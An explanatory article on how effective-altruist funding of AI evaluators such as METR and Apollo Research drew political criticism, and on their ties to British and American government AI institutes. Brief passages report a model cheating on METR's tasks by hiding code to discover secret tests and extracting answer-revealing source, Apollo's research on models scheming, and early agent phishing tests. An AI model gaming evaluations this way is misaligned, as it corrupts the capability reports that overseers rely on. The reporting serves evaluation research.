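# Political Criticism of AI Evaluators Funded by Effective Altruists, and Its Effect on Their Standing with Government

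## The evaluators, their donors and the government bodies they work with

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test artificial intelligence companies' models or review the companies' safety claims. METR, an American nonprofit, and Apollo Research, which started in London, come up most often in political arguments about this work. Both study frontier models, the most capable at a given time, for signs that they could cause very large-scale damage or escape their developers' control. Much of their funding has come from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

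Since 2023, journalists, politicians and rival experts have attacked the evaluators' ties to effective altruist donors. Some see the evaluators as part of an ideological lobby. Others think they are too close to the companies whose models they test. Over the same years, the British and American governments set up their own testing bodies, renamed them more than once, and worked with the evaluators. People dispute whether the critics are right and whether their criticism has changed how much the two governments rely on the evaluators.

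### A capability test from start to finish

Evaluators write tasks that only a model with some worrying ability could complete, run the model on them, score the results, and interpret the score. The last step is harder than it sounds. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, is a good example because so much of the difficulty is publicly visible.

OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, whose name suggests the usual safeguards were off (METR, 2026). The testers could also read the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI provided both a guide to setting up its coding software and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

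METR then started the model on its suite of software tasks. To complete one, a model has to plan, run commands, read the output and try again. Tasks in an earlier suite were grouped into families. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives the example of web hacking, where one task might involve inserting commands into a site's database and another planting a malicious script in a page. METR aims the suite especially at cyberattacks, AI research, and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt.

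Skilled people have done such tasks while being timed, so each task has a length in human working time. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. For a task that takes a person *t* hours, the model's estimated chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR publishes *h*, the task length at which the chance is one half, as the model's "50% time horizon". A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, not that the model itself runs for ten hours.

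METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had run on the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

The estimate then depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave an estimate of more than 270 hours, far outside the range the suite can measure. Excluding the affected runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours; the upper bound is about five and a half years of full-time work. Seven months earlier, METR had estimated a horizon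 of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR declined to endorse any of the figures. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. From these it judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy. That conclusion may well have been sensible, but it was a judgement based partly on data from the company under test, so a reader who distrusts METR cannot verify it from the figures alone.

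METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR says the review covered only confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. It told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and that they should not take the exercise for "robust formal oversight".

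### METR and Apollo Research

METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. According to METR's *Updates*, 2023 was its first full year of operation, and on 4 December 2023 it left ARC and took its present name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. METR, also a nonprofit, lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leadership and policy staff. In August 2026 it reported that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months.

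Its first public report on methods, from 2023, now seems dated. *ARC Evals new report* describes how the staff built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and set them 12 tasks bearing on whether a model could gather resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. One task was to get a Harvard student's login details by phishing, which required the agent to research its target, build and host a fake login page, and write a plausible message. The student was a volunteer, people supervised every step, and no email left the organisation. The agent drafted emails and built part of a website, but made several crucial errors. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and ARC Evals concluded that casual users were unlikely to build a dangerous autonomous agent with either model.

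One reader objected immediately. GPT-4 had failed a task that involved counting dogs in a picture, but in a quick trial the reader got ChatGPT to do it by passing back only the error messages. The reader argued that the test should establish whether *any* agent could do the task, given a reasonable number of tries and some help. ARC Evals replied that solving pieces of a task is different from finishing it alone, and that it had never presented its agents as an upper limit. Both points seem right. Getting a model to perform at its best, which evaluators call elicitation, is a skill, and a failed test shows only that one agent, set up in one way, failed.

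METR's list of model evaluations has since grown to 15 reports, running from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels 12 of them as done in partnership with the developer and three, all on Chinese models, as done with no company involvement. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies let it use their models for free. It has recently moved from testing single models towards examining the companies' internal arrangements. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how they use them, for its Frontier Risk Report. A METR employee also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents.

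None of this makes METR an auditor in the sense that an accountant is. METR agrees with critics who say its early tests did not amount to oversight, and has been blunter about it than most of them. It wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations. The staff worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what they found and no formal assurance that the results would affect a release. With GPT-4, they could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never saw the final version before launch. That missing access mattered, because when ARC Evals later compared the two versions, the launch version completed three more tasks than the early one.

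Apollo Research opened in 2023 with a team of eight and a narrower focus than METR. It said in its founding announcement that it would study deception, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but hides that it does not. Apollo therefore emphasizes what a model is inclined to do, while METR has mostly studied what a model is able to do. Unlike METR, which avoided the word "auditor", Apollo said it intended to serve as an external auditor for the leading companies. At first it had no charitable status of its own and operated under that of Rethink Priorities, an American research charity.

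Apollo Research now prefers the term "scheming", which its *About Apollo* defines as covertly pursuing misaligned objectives. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 before release and published what it calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme "in context", meaning in pursuit of a goal they pick up from the material they are given. A year later it worked with OpenAI on ways to train the behaviour out.

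In January 2026, Apollo changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits but whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its work was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The company raised a first round of investment led by the venture firm 50Y and now sells a tool for monitoring AI coding agents. To protect its mission, it reserved two board seats for directors independent of the company and its funders. Only one of those seats existed at the time, because the board had just three members, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, took it. Philanthropy still covers part of Apollo's research and policy work. The common description of the evaluators as charities funded by donations is therefore accurate for METR, but for Apollo only up to 2025.

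### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism took shape around 2010 among philosophers and charity analysts who thought donors should compare causes before giving. The philosopher Peter Singer supplied much of the moral argument, which is that a person who can save a stranger's life at modest cost should do so, however far away the stranger lives. Cheap, well-tested health programmes, such as bed nets against malaria, were the obvious first choice, and they still receive a great deal of the movement's money.

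Effective altruists use the same method to assess AI testing as they use to assess bed nets. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest effective altruist funder, ranks causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). If people lost control of AI systems more capable than themselves, the harm could reach everyone alive, and on some ethical views the people who would have lived later count as well, so even a small chance of this makes the problem important. It was also neglected, as very few donors funded work on it a decade ago. Coefficient Giving argues that donors can help because competing firms will spend too little on safety, since they benefit quickly from faster AI while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people.

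A person can accept effective altruism's whole method without giving priority to AI safety. Nobody can count averted catastrophes the way charity analysts estimate how many children were saved from malaria. Coefficient Giving makes a similar concession about bioterrorism risk, where it finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates less illuminating and relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. The case for AI safety depends on the same kind of judgement, and many effective altruists who have considered it prefer to give to global health or animal welfare. Only part of the movement gives priority to AI, and evaluation particularly appeals to that part because a good test is useful even to someone who is unsure whether the danger is real.

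Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Their foundation, Good Ventures, formed a partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the partners named it Open Philanthropy in 2014. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). But Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes it as working mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures for most of its history.

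Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, saying it wanted a name that reflected the many donors it now worked with. It had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. The couple themselves had given more than $4 billion through it.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of about $2.2 million to Apollo. AI is one of more than a dozen causes it funds, including housing reform, lead poisoning and farm animals. In July 2026, it announced $1 billion for GiveWell's global health and development work, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. It has also funded the effective altruism community itself, as The Chronicle of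 Philanthropy noted. This interests critics most because the same donors support both the movement and some of the experts who advise governments on the movement's concerns.

### The British and American institutes

Britain set up its testing body first. The OECD traces it to the Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023, which had become the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records that ministers made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit on AI safety. Its founding mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on the institute's *Fourth progress report*. It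 has remained inside central government throughout and is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The American body also dates from 2023. It started as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025, as NIST (2025) told its staff and partners. By early November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The two sections on Washington cover the politics of these changes. In 2025, a summary by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, listed voluntary agreements with private developers "and evaluators" among the body's tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence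 (CAISSI)* lists them too, so outside evaluators have kept their role, at least on paper.

In 2023 the British government wanted outside help as well as its own institute, mostly because it had hardly any staff who knew the subject. In *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the British body's first progress report, Ian Hogarth (2023) treated the shortage as a problem of "state capacity", which he measured in years of experience at the frontier of AI. According to an extract from the report, the whole team had a little over 50 such years between them after 11 weeks of hiring. Hogarth counted this as a tenfold increase, which means the state had started with about five. He wrote that leading on AI safety did not mean "starting from scratch or working alone", and the UK government named ARC Evals among its first partners.

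Access to the models was another reason. Neither government could compel a company to hand over an unreleased model in 2023. *Frontier AI Taskforce* reported that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce deep access. But a team that has never run such a test can do little with that access, and ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic and knew what to ask for.

Governments also compete with AI companies for the same small pool of researchers, and the American institute has never had the budget to match the companies' pay. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At $500,000 each, which would be ordinary pay at a leading AI company, that would cover 20 researchers and leave nothing for computers. METR's donors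 committed seven times the institute's annual allocation in half a year. A nonprofit with that backing can hire people the American institute cannot, which makes its help attractive to government and its donors a subject of political interest.

Governments' need for outside evaluators can also shrink for reasons unrelated to ideology. By May 2024 the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers of its own. METR had anticipated this possibility when it listed the unknowns that would decide its future as a third-party evaluator, which included whether governments would prefer to do the work in-house.

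### Four signs of government standing

Government standing means how far a government relies on an evaluator. Nobody publishes a measure of it, but it leaves traces of four kinds.

Contracts and agreements, such as ARC Evals' 2023 partnership with the British taskforce, are the easiest government ties to check. METR now counts the AI Security Institute as both a partner and a funder, belongs to a consortium that NIST set up around the original American institute, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

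METR sent comments to American agencies on draft rules and guidance at least five times between June 2023 and March 2025. Anyone can respond when an agency asks for public comments, so the letters show METR's interest in government but are weak evidence that agencies wanted its views. Invitations to testify are stronger evidence, and METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, both testified to the US Senate in the autumn of 2026. However, interest from senators doesn't tell us what the White House or the Commerce Department thinks of either organization.

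A government can appoint people from an evaluator to individual roles. According to *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the taskforce's first advisory board included Paul Christiano, a co-founder of ARC. ARC Evals was still part of ARC at the time.

Official use of findings is the most important sign and the hardest to establish. Apollo points out that its research entered the US Congressional record in 2024. This is weak evidence, because a single member of Congress can put a document into the record. Stronger evidence would be an official decision, a rule or a published government assessment based on an evaluator's results. If the criticism damaged the evaluators' standing, at least one of the four signs should have weakened afterward but held steady where the critics had no influence. The later sections on Britain and Washington examine each sign for such a change.

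## The charge that donors steered policy towards extinction risk

Many of the later attacks on effective altruist money in Washington go back to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article that the news site Politico published on 13 October 2023. Brendan Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He linked the fellows to a wider network that wanted the government to focus on long-term dangers, above all the chance that AI could wipe out humanity. His sources feared that this focus would lead Congress to neglect the harm AI was already doing. Politico's European edition had already run a similar article about Rishi Sunak's advisers.

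### The Horizon fellowship

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and helps place them in government or at think tanks for a year or two. Most of the early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group, a small sum by Washington standards. Five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying that year, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). The arrangement is legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the federal agencies, and it gives offices that cannot afford an AI specialist one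 for free.

Bordelon named four Senate offices, two congressional committees and three departments where fellows worked or had worked. Most of the congressional hosts told him something about the fellows' work.

| Host | Fellow's field | Host's reply to Bordelon |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | The senator decides policy; senior aides supervise the fellow |
| Senator Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI | No response |
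| Senator Todd Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | The fellow has limited involvement in AI policy |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI; came straight from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on the senator's licensing plan |
| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under the committee's policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI; later a permanent employee | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act |
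| Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State | AI | None reported |

These were influential offices. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were the Senate majority leader's chief lieutenants on AI legislation, and Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had just proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI.

Bordelon documented the money and the placements well. He also found an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' tasks, and photographs of two of them inside a closed Senate forum on AI that September. But he did not identify a clause in any bill that a fellow had written, or an instruction from Open Philanthropy to any fellow. He inferred from who paid the fellows and where they worked that they were shifting policy. That inference may be fair, but it falls far short of "took over Washington". Four days later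 Lazzaro went further, telling readers of Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

Bordelon's other complaint was about Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, a senior Open Philanthropy official, sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowship a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that the idea of a profit motive was misguided. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about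 $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). These steps largely address the concern about private profit, but they don't answer Stretton, who thought that congressional fellows should stay off any issue on which their funder has policy interests, as Open Philanthropy plainly did.

### RAND and President Biden's order

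The evidence of influence is stronger at RAND, a think tank that has advised the American government for decades, than at Horizon. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, and let its chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money. Also in April, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed several people at the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group, a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman told Bordelon that Alstott wanted discretion because the plan was unfinished. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said that what he heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

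President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and in mid-December Bordelon reported that RAND had helped write it. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to Matheny in which Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, summarised the report. According to Cruz, Politico had found that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. Shortly before the signing, Matheny had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" the order. RAND's spokesman later described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

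So RAND did take part, and only the extent is in dispute. Cruz pointed out that the order took up all six recommendations that Alstott had made in his Senate testimony. The overlap is suggestive, but it doesn't establish who thought of the ideas first. Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre on biological threats, had co-written a report on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model). He gave a counterexample in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, saying that the order's provisions on weights had already appeared in voluntary commitments to the White House months before his report came out. The order also required reports from companies, not the licences that Alstott had proposed to Congress.

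Nevo disliked what he called Politico's "conspiratorial tone", and said that giving research to policymakers was "literally what we do". That is a reasonable defence against a charge of impropriety, but not against a charge of influence, which was Bordelon's main point. Still, Open Philanthropy seems to have paid people who already agreed with it, rather than bought their advice. Matheny and Alstott had worked together on technology policy in the Biden White House before they joined RAND in 2022, so they had their contacts, and very likely their opinions, before the 2023 grants arrived.

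On 3 December, Bordelon reported that technology giants such as Google and Microsoft were also funding key congressional staff in the AI debate, which makes it hard to dismiss his series as a vendetta against effective altruists. Later that month he covered Congress's warning to NIST about a grant to RAND, and on 30 December he wrote about Silicon Valley's "AI warriors" in Washington. In February 2024 he reported that billionaire-funded AI "doomsayers" were stepping up their lobbying.

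### The argument about attention

The critics' argument does not assume bad faith. Congress seldom finds time for technology, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought it would get "one shot" at AI before moving on. If the people who explain AI to senators mostly worry about catastrophe, the one law that passes will be about catastrophe. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, listed bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy among the issues that would lose out, and others added jobs and working conditions. The editors of *Nature* had taken a similar line that summer. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly article on how the public should weigh such risks, records that they called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks.

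In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued that a focus on extinction risk would suit AI companies. They reasoned that a company loses no money by warning of extinction, since its profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter to anyone if it doesn't, whereas a rule against discrimination or manipulation costs the company money this year. They also objected to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, because the result outweighs any present harm. They wrote that work on extinction risk and work on present harms could help each other in principle but cannot in practice, because one way of thinking "is designed to override the other".

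This is a good objection to some philosophers, but it applies less well to the main donor, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy never let that arithmetic decide its whole budget, and it later promised $1 billion to GiveWell, which it would have had little reason to do if it cared only about extinction.

Licensing was the critics' chief example of a rule that would help large companies. Raji expected that only a few of them could meet the terms, which would entrench their lead. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would burden the companies with vast resources and leave start-ups alone. Both can be right, because a threshold spares start-ups that build small models but obstructs those that hope to catch up with OpenAI. The industry was also divided. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks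 like picking winners".

Writers on the left criticised effective altruism again in the autumn of 2026, while the Trump administration was also attacking it, but the emphasis had moved from what Congress was neglecting to who had the money. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, argued in The Nation that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump complained about. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in the New Republic, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accused effective altruists of spending more and more of their money on one another.

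### Did the donors direct the fellows?

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, told Bordelon that the fellowship served no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in choosing, training or placing them. Both men said that other programmes, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund technical fellows in Congress. The comparison is fair, but those two groups are slightly less independent of Horizon than they look. Horizon has given them $240,000 and $150,000 respectively, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from tax filings.

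Some of the evidence counts against Horizon. Bordelon found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The effective altruism movement's job board lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". In 2023, Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated independently, but he did not answer a question about how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which also compiles tax filings, lists $11.8 million that year from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, or about 99% of the 2023 gifts on its list.

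Other evidence supports Zwetsloot. The fellows' hosts set their work, and those hosts are politically mixed. In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025), the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. Some fellows have published essays criticising the apocalyptic arguments and opposing heavy regulation of AI, which a lobbying operation would be unlikely to fund.

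AlgorithmWatch's best example of direct influence does not demonstrate it. Loi and colleagues noted that the fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. But the majority leader chose Heinrich, and nothing in the example connects Katz to that choice.

Nobody has produced evidence that donors directed the fellows they funded. It is more plausible that they influenced policy by choosing whom to fund. A donor who wants Congress to think harder about catastrophe can pay for people likely to care about it, then leave them alone. That influence is real even if every fellow is honest and every senator makes up his own mind. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, sensibly proposed full disclosure of where the fellows come from as a remedy.

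Zwetsloot's other defence was that Horizon filled a gap. He said that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and hoped that programmes like his would become unnecessary, which has not happened. That October, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported that no member of the House appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI. Horizon has grown, with more than 80 placements since 2022 and 35 more fellows due in 2026, its largest group so far, according to its advertisement for a *Senior Program Associate* early that year. These figures show no clear sign that Horizon lost hosts because of the bad press.

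### Did present harms lose out?

When Bordelon's sources claimed that talk of extinction risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms, hardly anyone had tested the idea. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 from Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes or, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

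The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with the critics' charge. However, the difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

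*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post written from the safety side, cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This overstates the study, which measured what members of the public felt after reading a few headlines. Venkatasubramanian was talking about the time of 535 legislators and their staff, and people can worry about two things at once much more easily than a Senate committee can mark up two bills.

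The policies are better evidence on that point. Biden's order, which RAND helped with, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of extinction would divert resources and legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills in 2023 on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy technology. Two days after the order, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Congress passed neither a licensing law nor a general privacy law in 2023 or 2024. If extinction risk had taken up the one chance to legislate, Congress should have passed a law about it, and it did not.

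The British summit of November 2023 is the best example in support of the charge, since three of its four sessions on risk dealt with catastrophe. The organisers argued that existing international and domestic processes could better handle other risks. The strong version of the distraction claim looks wrong for Washington in 2023. A weaker version is hard to rule out. Without Horizon and RAND, the same offices might have spent more time on bias and privacy, but no one has a record of how they spent their time.

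### Evaluators in the early criticism

Third-party evaluators hardly featured in any of this. Bordelon's October article names Horizon, RAND, the Center for AI Safety, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security. It mentions neither ARC Evals, later renamed METR, nor Apollo Research. The dispute over the US institute's appointment of Paul Christiano, whose old organisation had housed ARC Evals, began only in 2024.

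Most of the charge against policy staff does not apply to evaluators. Fellows and think tank scientists advise officials in private, and outsiders find it very hard to tell what difference they made. Evaluators publish at least some of their tasks, scores and conclusions, which sceptics can dispute. METR and Apollo also did not pay the salary of anyone in the Senate.

The argument about attention does apply to evaluators. METR tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or copy itself, rather than whether it discriminates between job applicants, largely because of its donors' priorities. A government that relies on such groups for most of its outside testing will know more about the risks they test for than about others. Section 4 of Biden's order also made safety tests part of federal policy, so a politician who thought that donors had bought section 4 had a reason to distrust the testers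 too.

### The same facts on the right

Conservatives picked up the Politico material early. The Daily Caller News Foundation repeated the October story and added its own description of Open Philanthropy as a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. Cruz went further in a Senate Commerce Committee letter of September 2024. He treated the executive order as a continuation of the Biden administration's "censorship" of social media, and asked RAND for the names of everyone who had worked on it. He also wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, when most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. The letter cites Politico and "The Siren Song of 'AI Safety'", an essay from the website Tech Policy Press.

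The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, revived the story in 2025 with its article on Horizon. The article reused Stretton's quotation from Politico but focused on a different policy: export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. It found two fellows whose official profiles mentioned work on such controls. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow before he introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for the best chips. Banks's office did not reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, so the connection rests on timing, as it did with Heinrich.

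In April 2026 the Examiner published new documents on hiring in the Biden White House, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny worked there from March 2021 to June 2022. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded, and assigned him to AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the think tank's funding. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China. In 2025 Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, urged the Trump administration to keep those restrictions.

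The documents weaken part of the story because they show that the public, not Open Philanthropy, paid for Buchanan. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. This does not apply to Horizon's fellows. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner cautioned that ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often back people who already agree with them. Anthropic's support for the controls in 2025 does not show that it arranged them years earlier, and many national security hawks with no link to effective altruism also wanted them.

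## The charge that AI safety groups are a movement opposed to American interests

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, objected that a few rich donors had frightened Americans away from a technology the country needed. He called the groups those donors funded the "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a hostile label for people who think AI may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible. Politico's sources had complained about effective altruist money for the opposite reason, because they worried that talk of extinction would stop Congress from regulating the harm AI was already doing.

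### Sacks and the "propaganda money"

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping groups that warn about AI. According to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, she had documented hundreds of groups that wanted advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. She put the total at more than $1 billion and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor.

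Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He took the gap as evidence that "propaganda money" had changed the American debate.

Open Philanthropy replied that technology and scientific progress had drastically improved human well-being, which was why much of its work was in those areas. It said AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "unprecedented risks", a view that its spokesperson said leaders across the political spectrum shared. The reply answers the charge of hating technology reasonably well, but it does not address the poll.

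The poll doesn't show that the donors caused American pessimism. A gap between two countries at one moment has many possible causes, and the Chinese state controls the press, so 83% is hardly a neutral baseline. To blame the donors, Sacks would need to show that American optimism fell as their money arrived, or that it held up in similar countries where they spent little. At Davos in January 2026 he called American pessimism a "self-inflicted injury", but he also said that optimism about AI was a lot lower in Western countries generally (Fortune, 2026). If pessimism extends across the West, donors who concentrate on Washington probably aren't the main cause.

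Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a different objection. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about, so if the money was meant to make the public fear extinction, it hadn't worked.

Sacks also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI". Amodei replied with a long statement that Anthropic's models were not politically biased and that the company was committed to American leadership in AI, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes. So by the end of 2025, critics already suspected the later campaign's targets, the donors and the company, of being on the wrong political side.

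### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 set off the campaign. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his public note, in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

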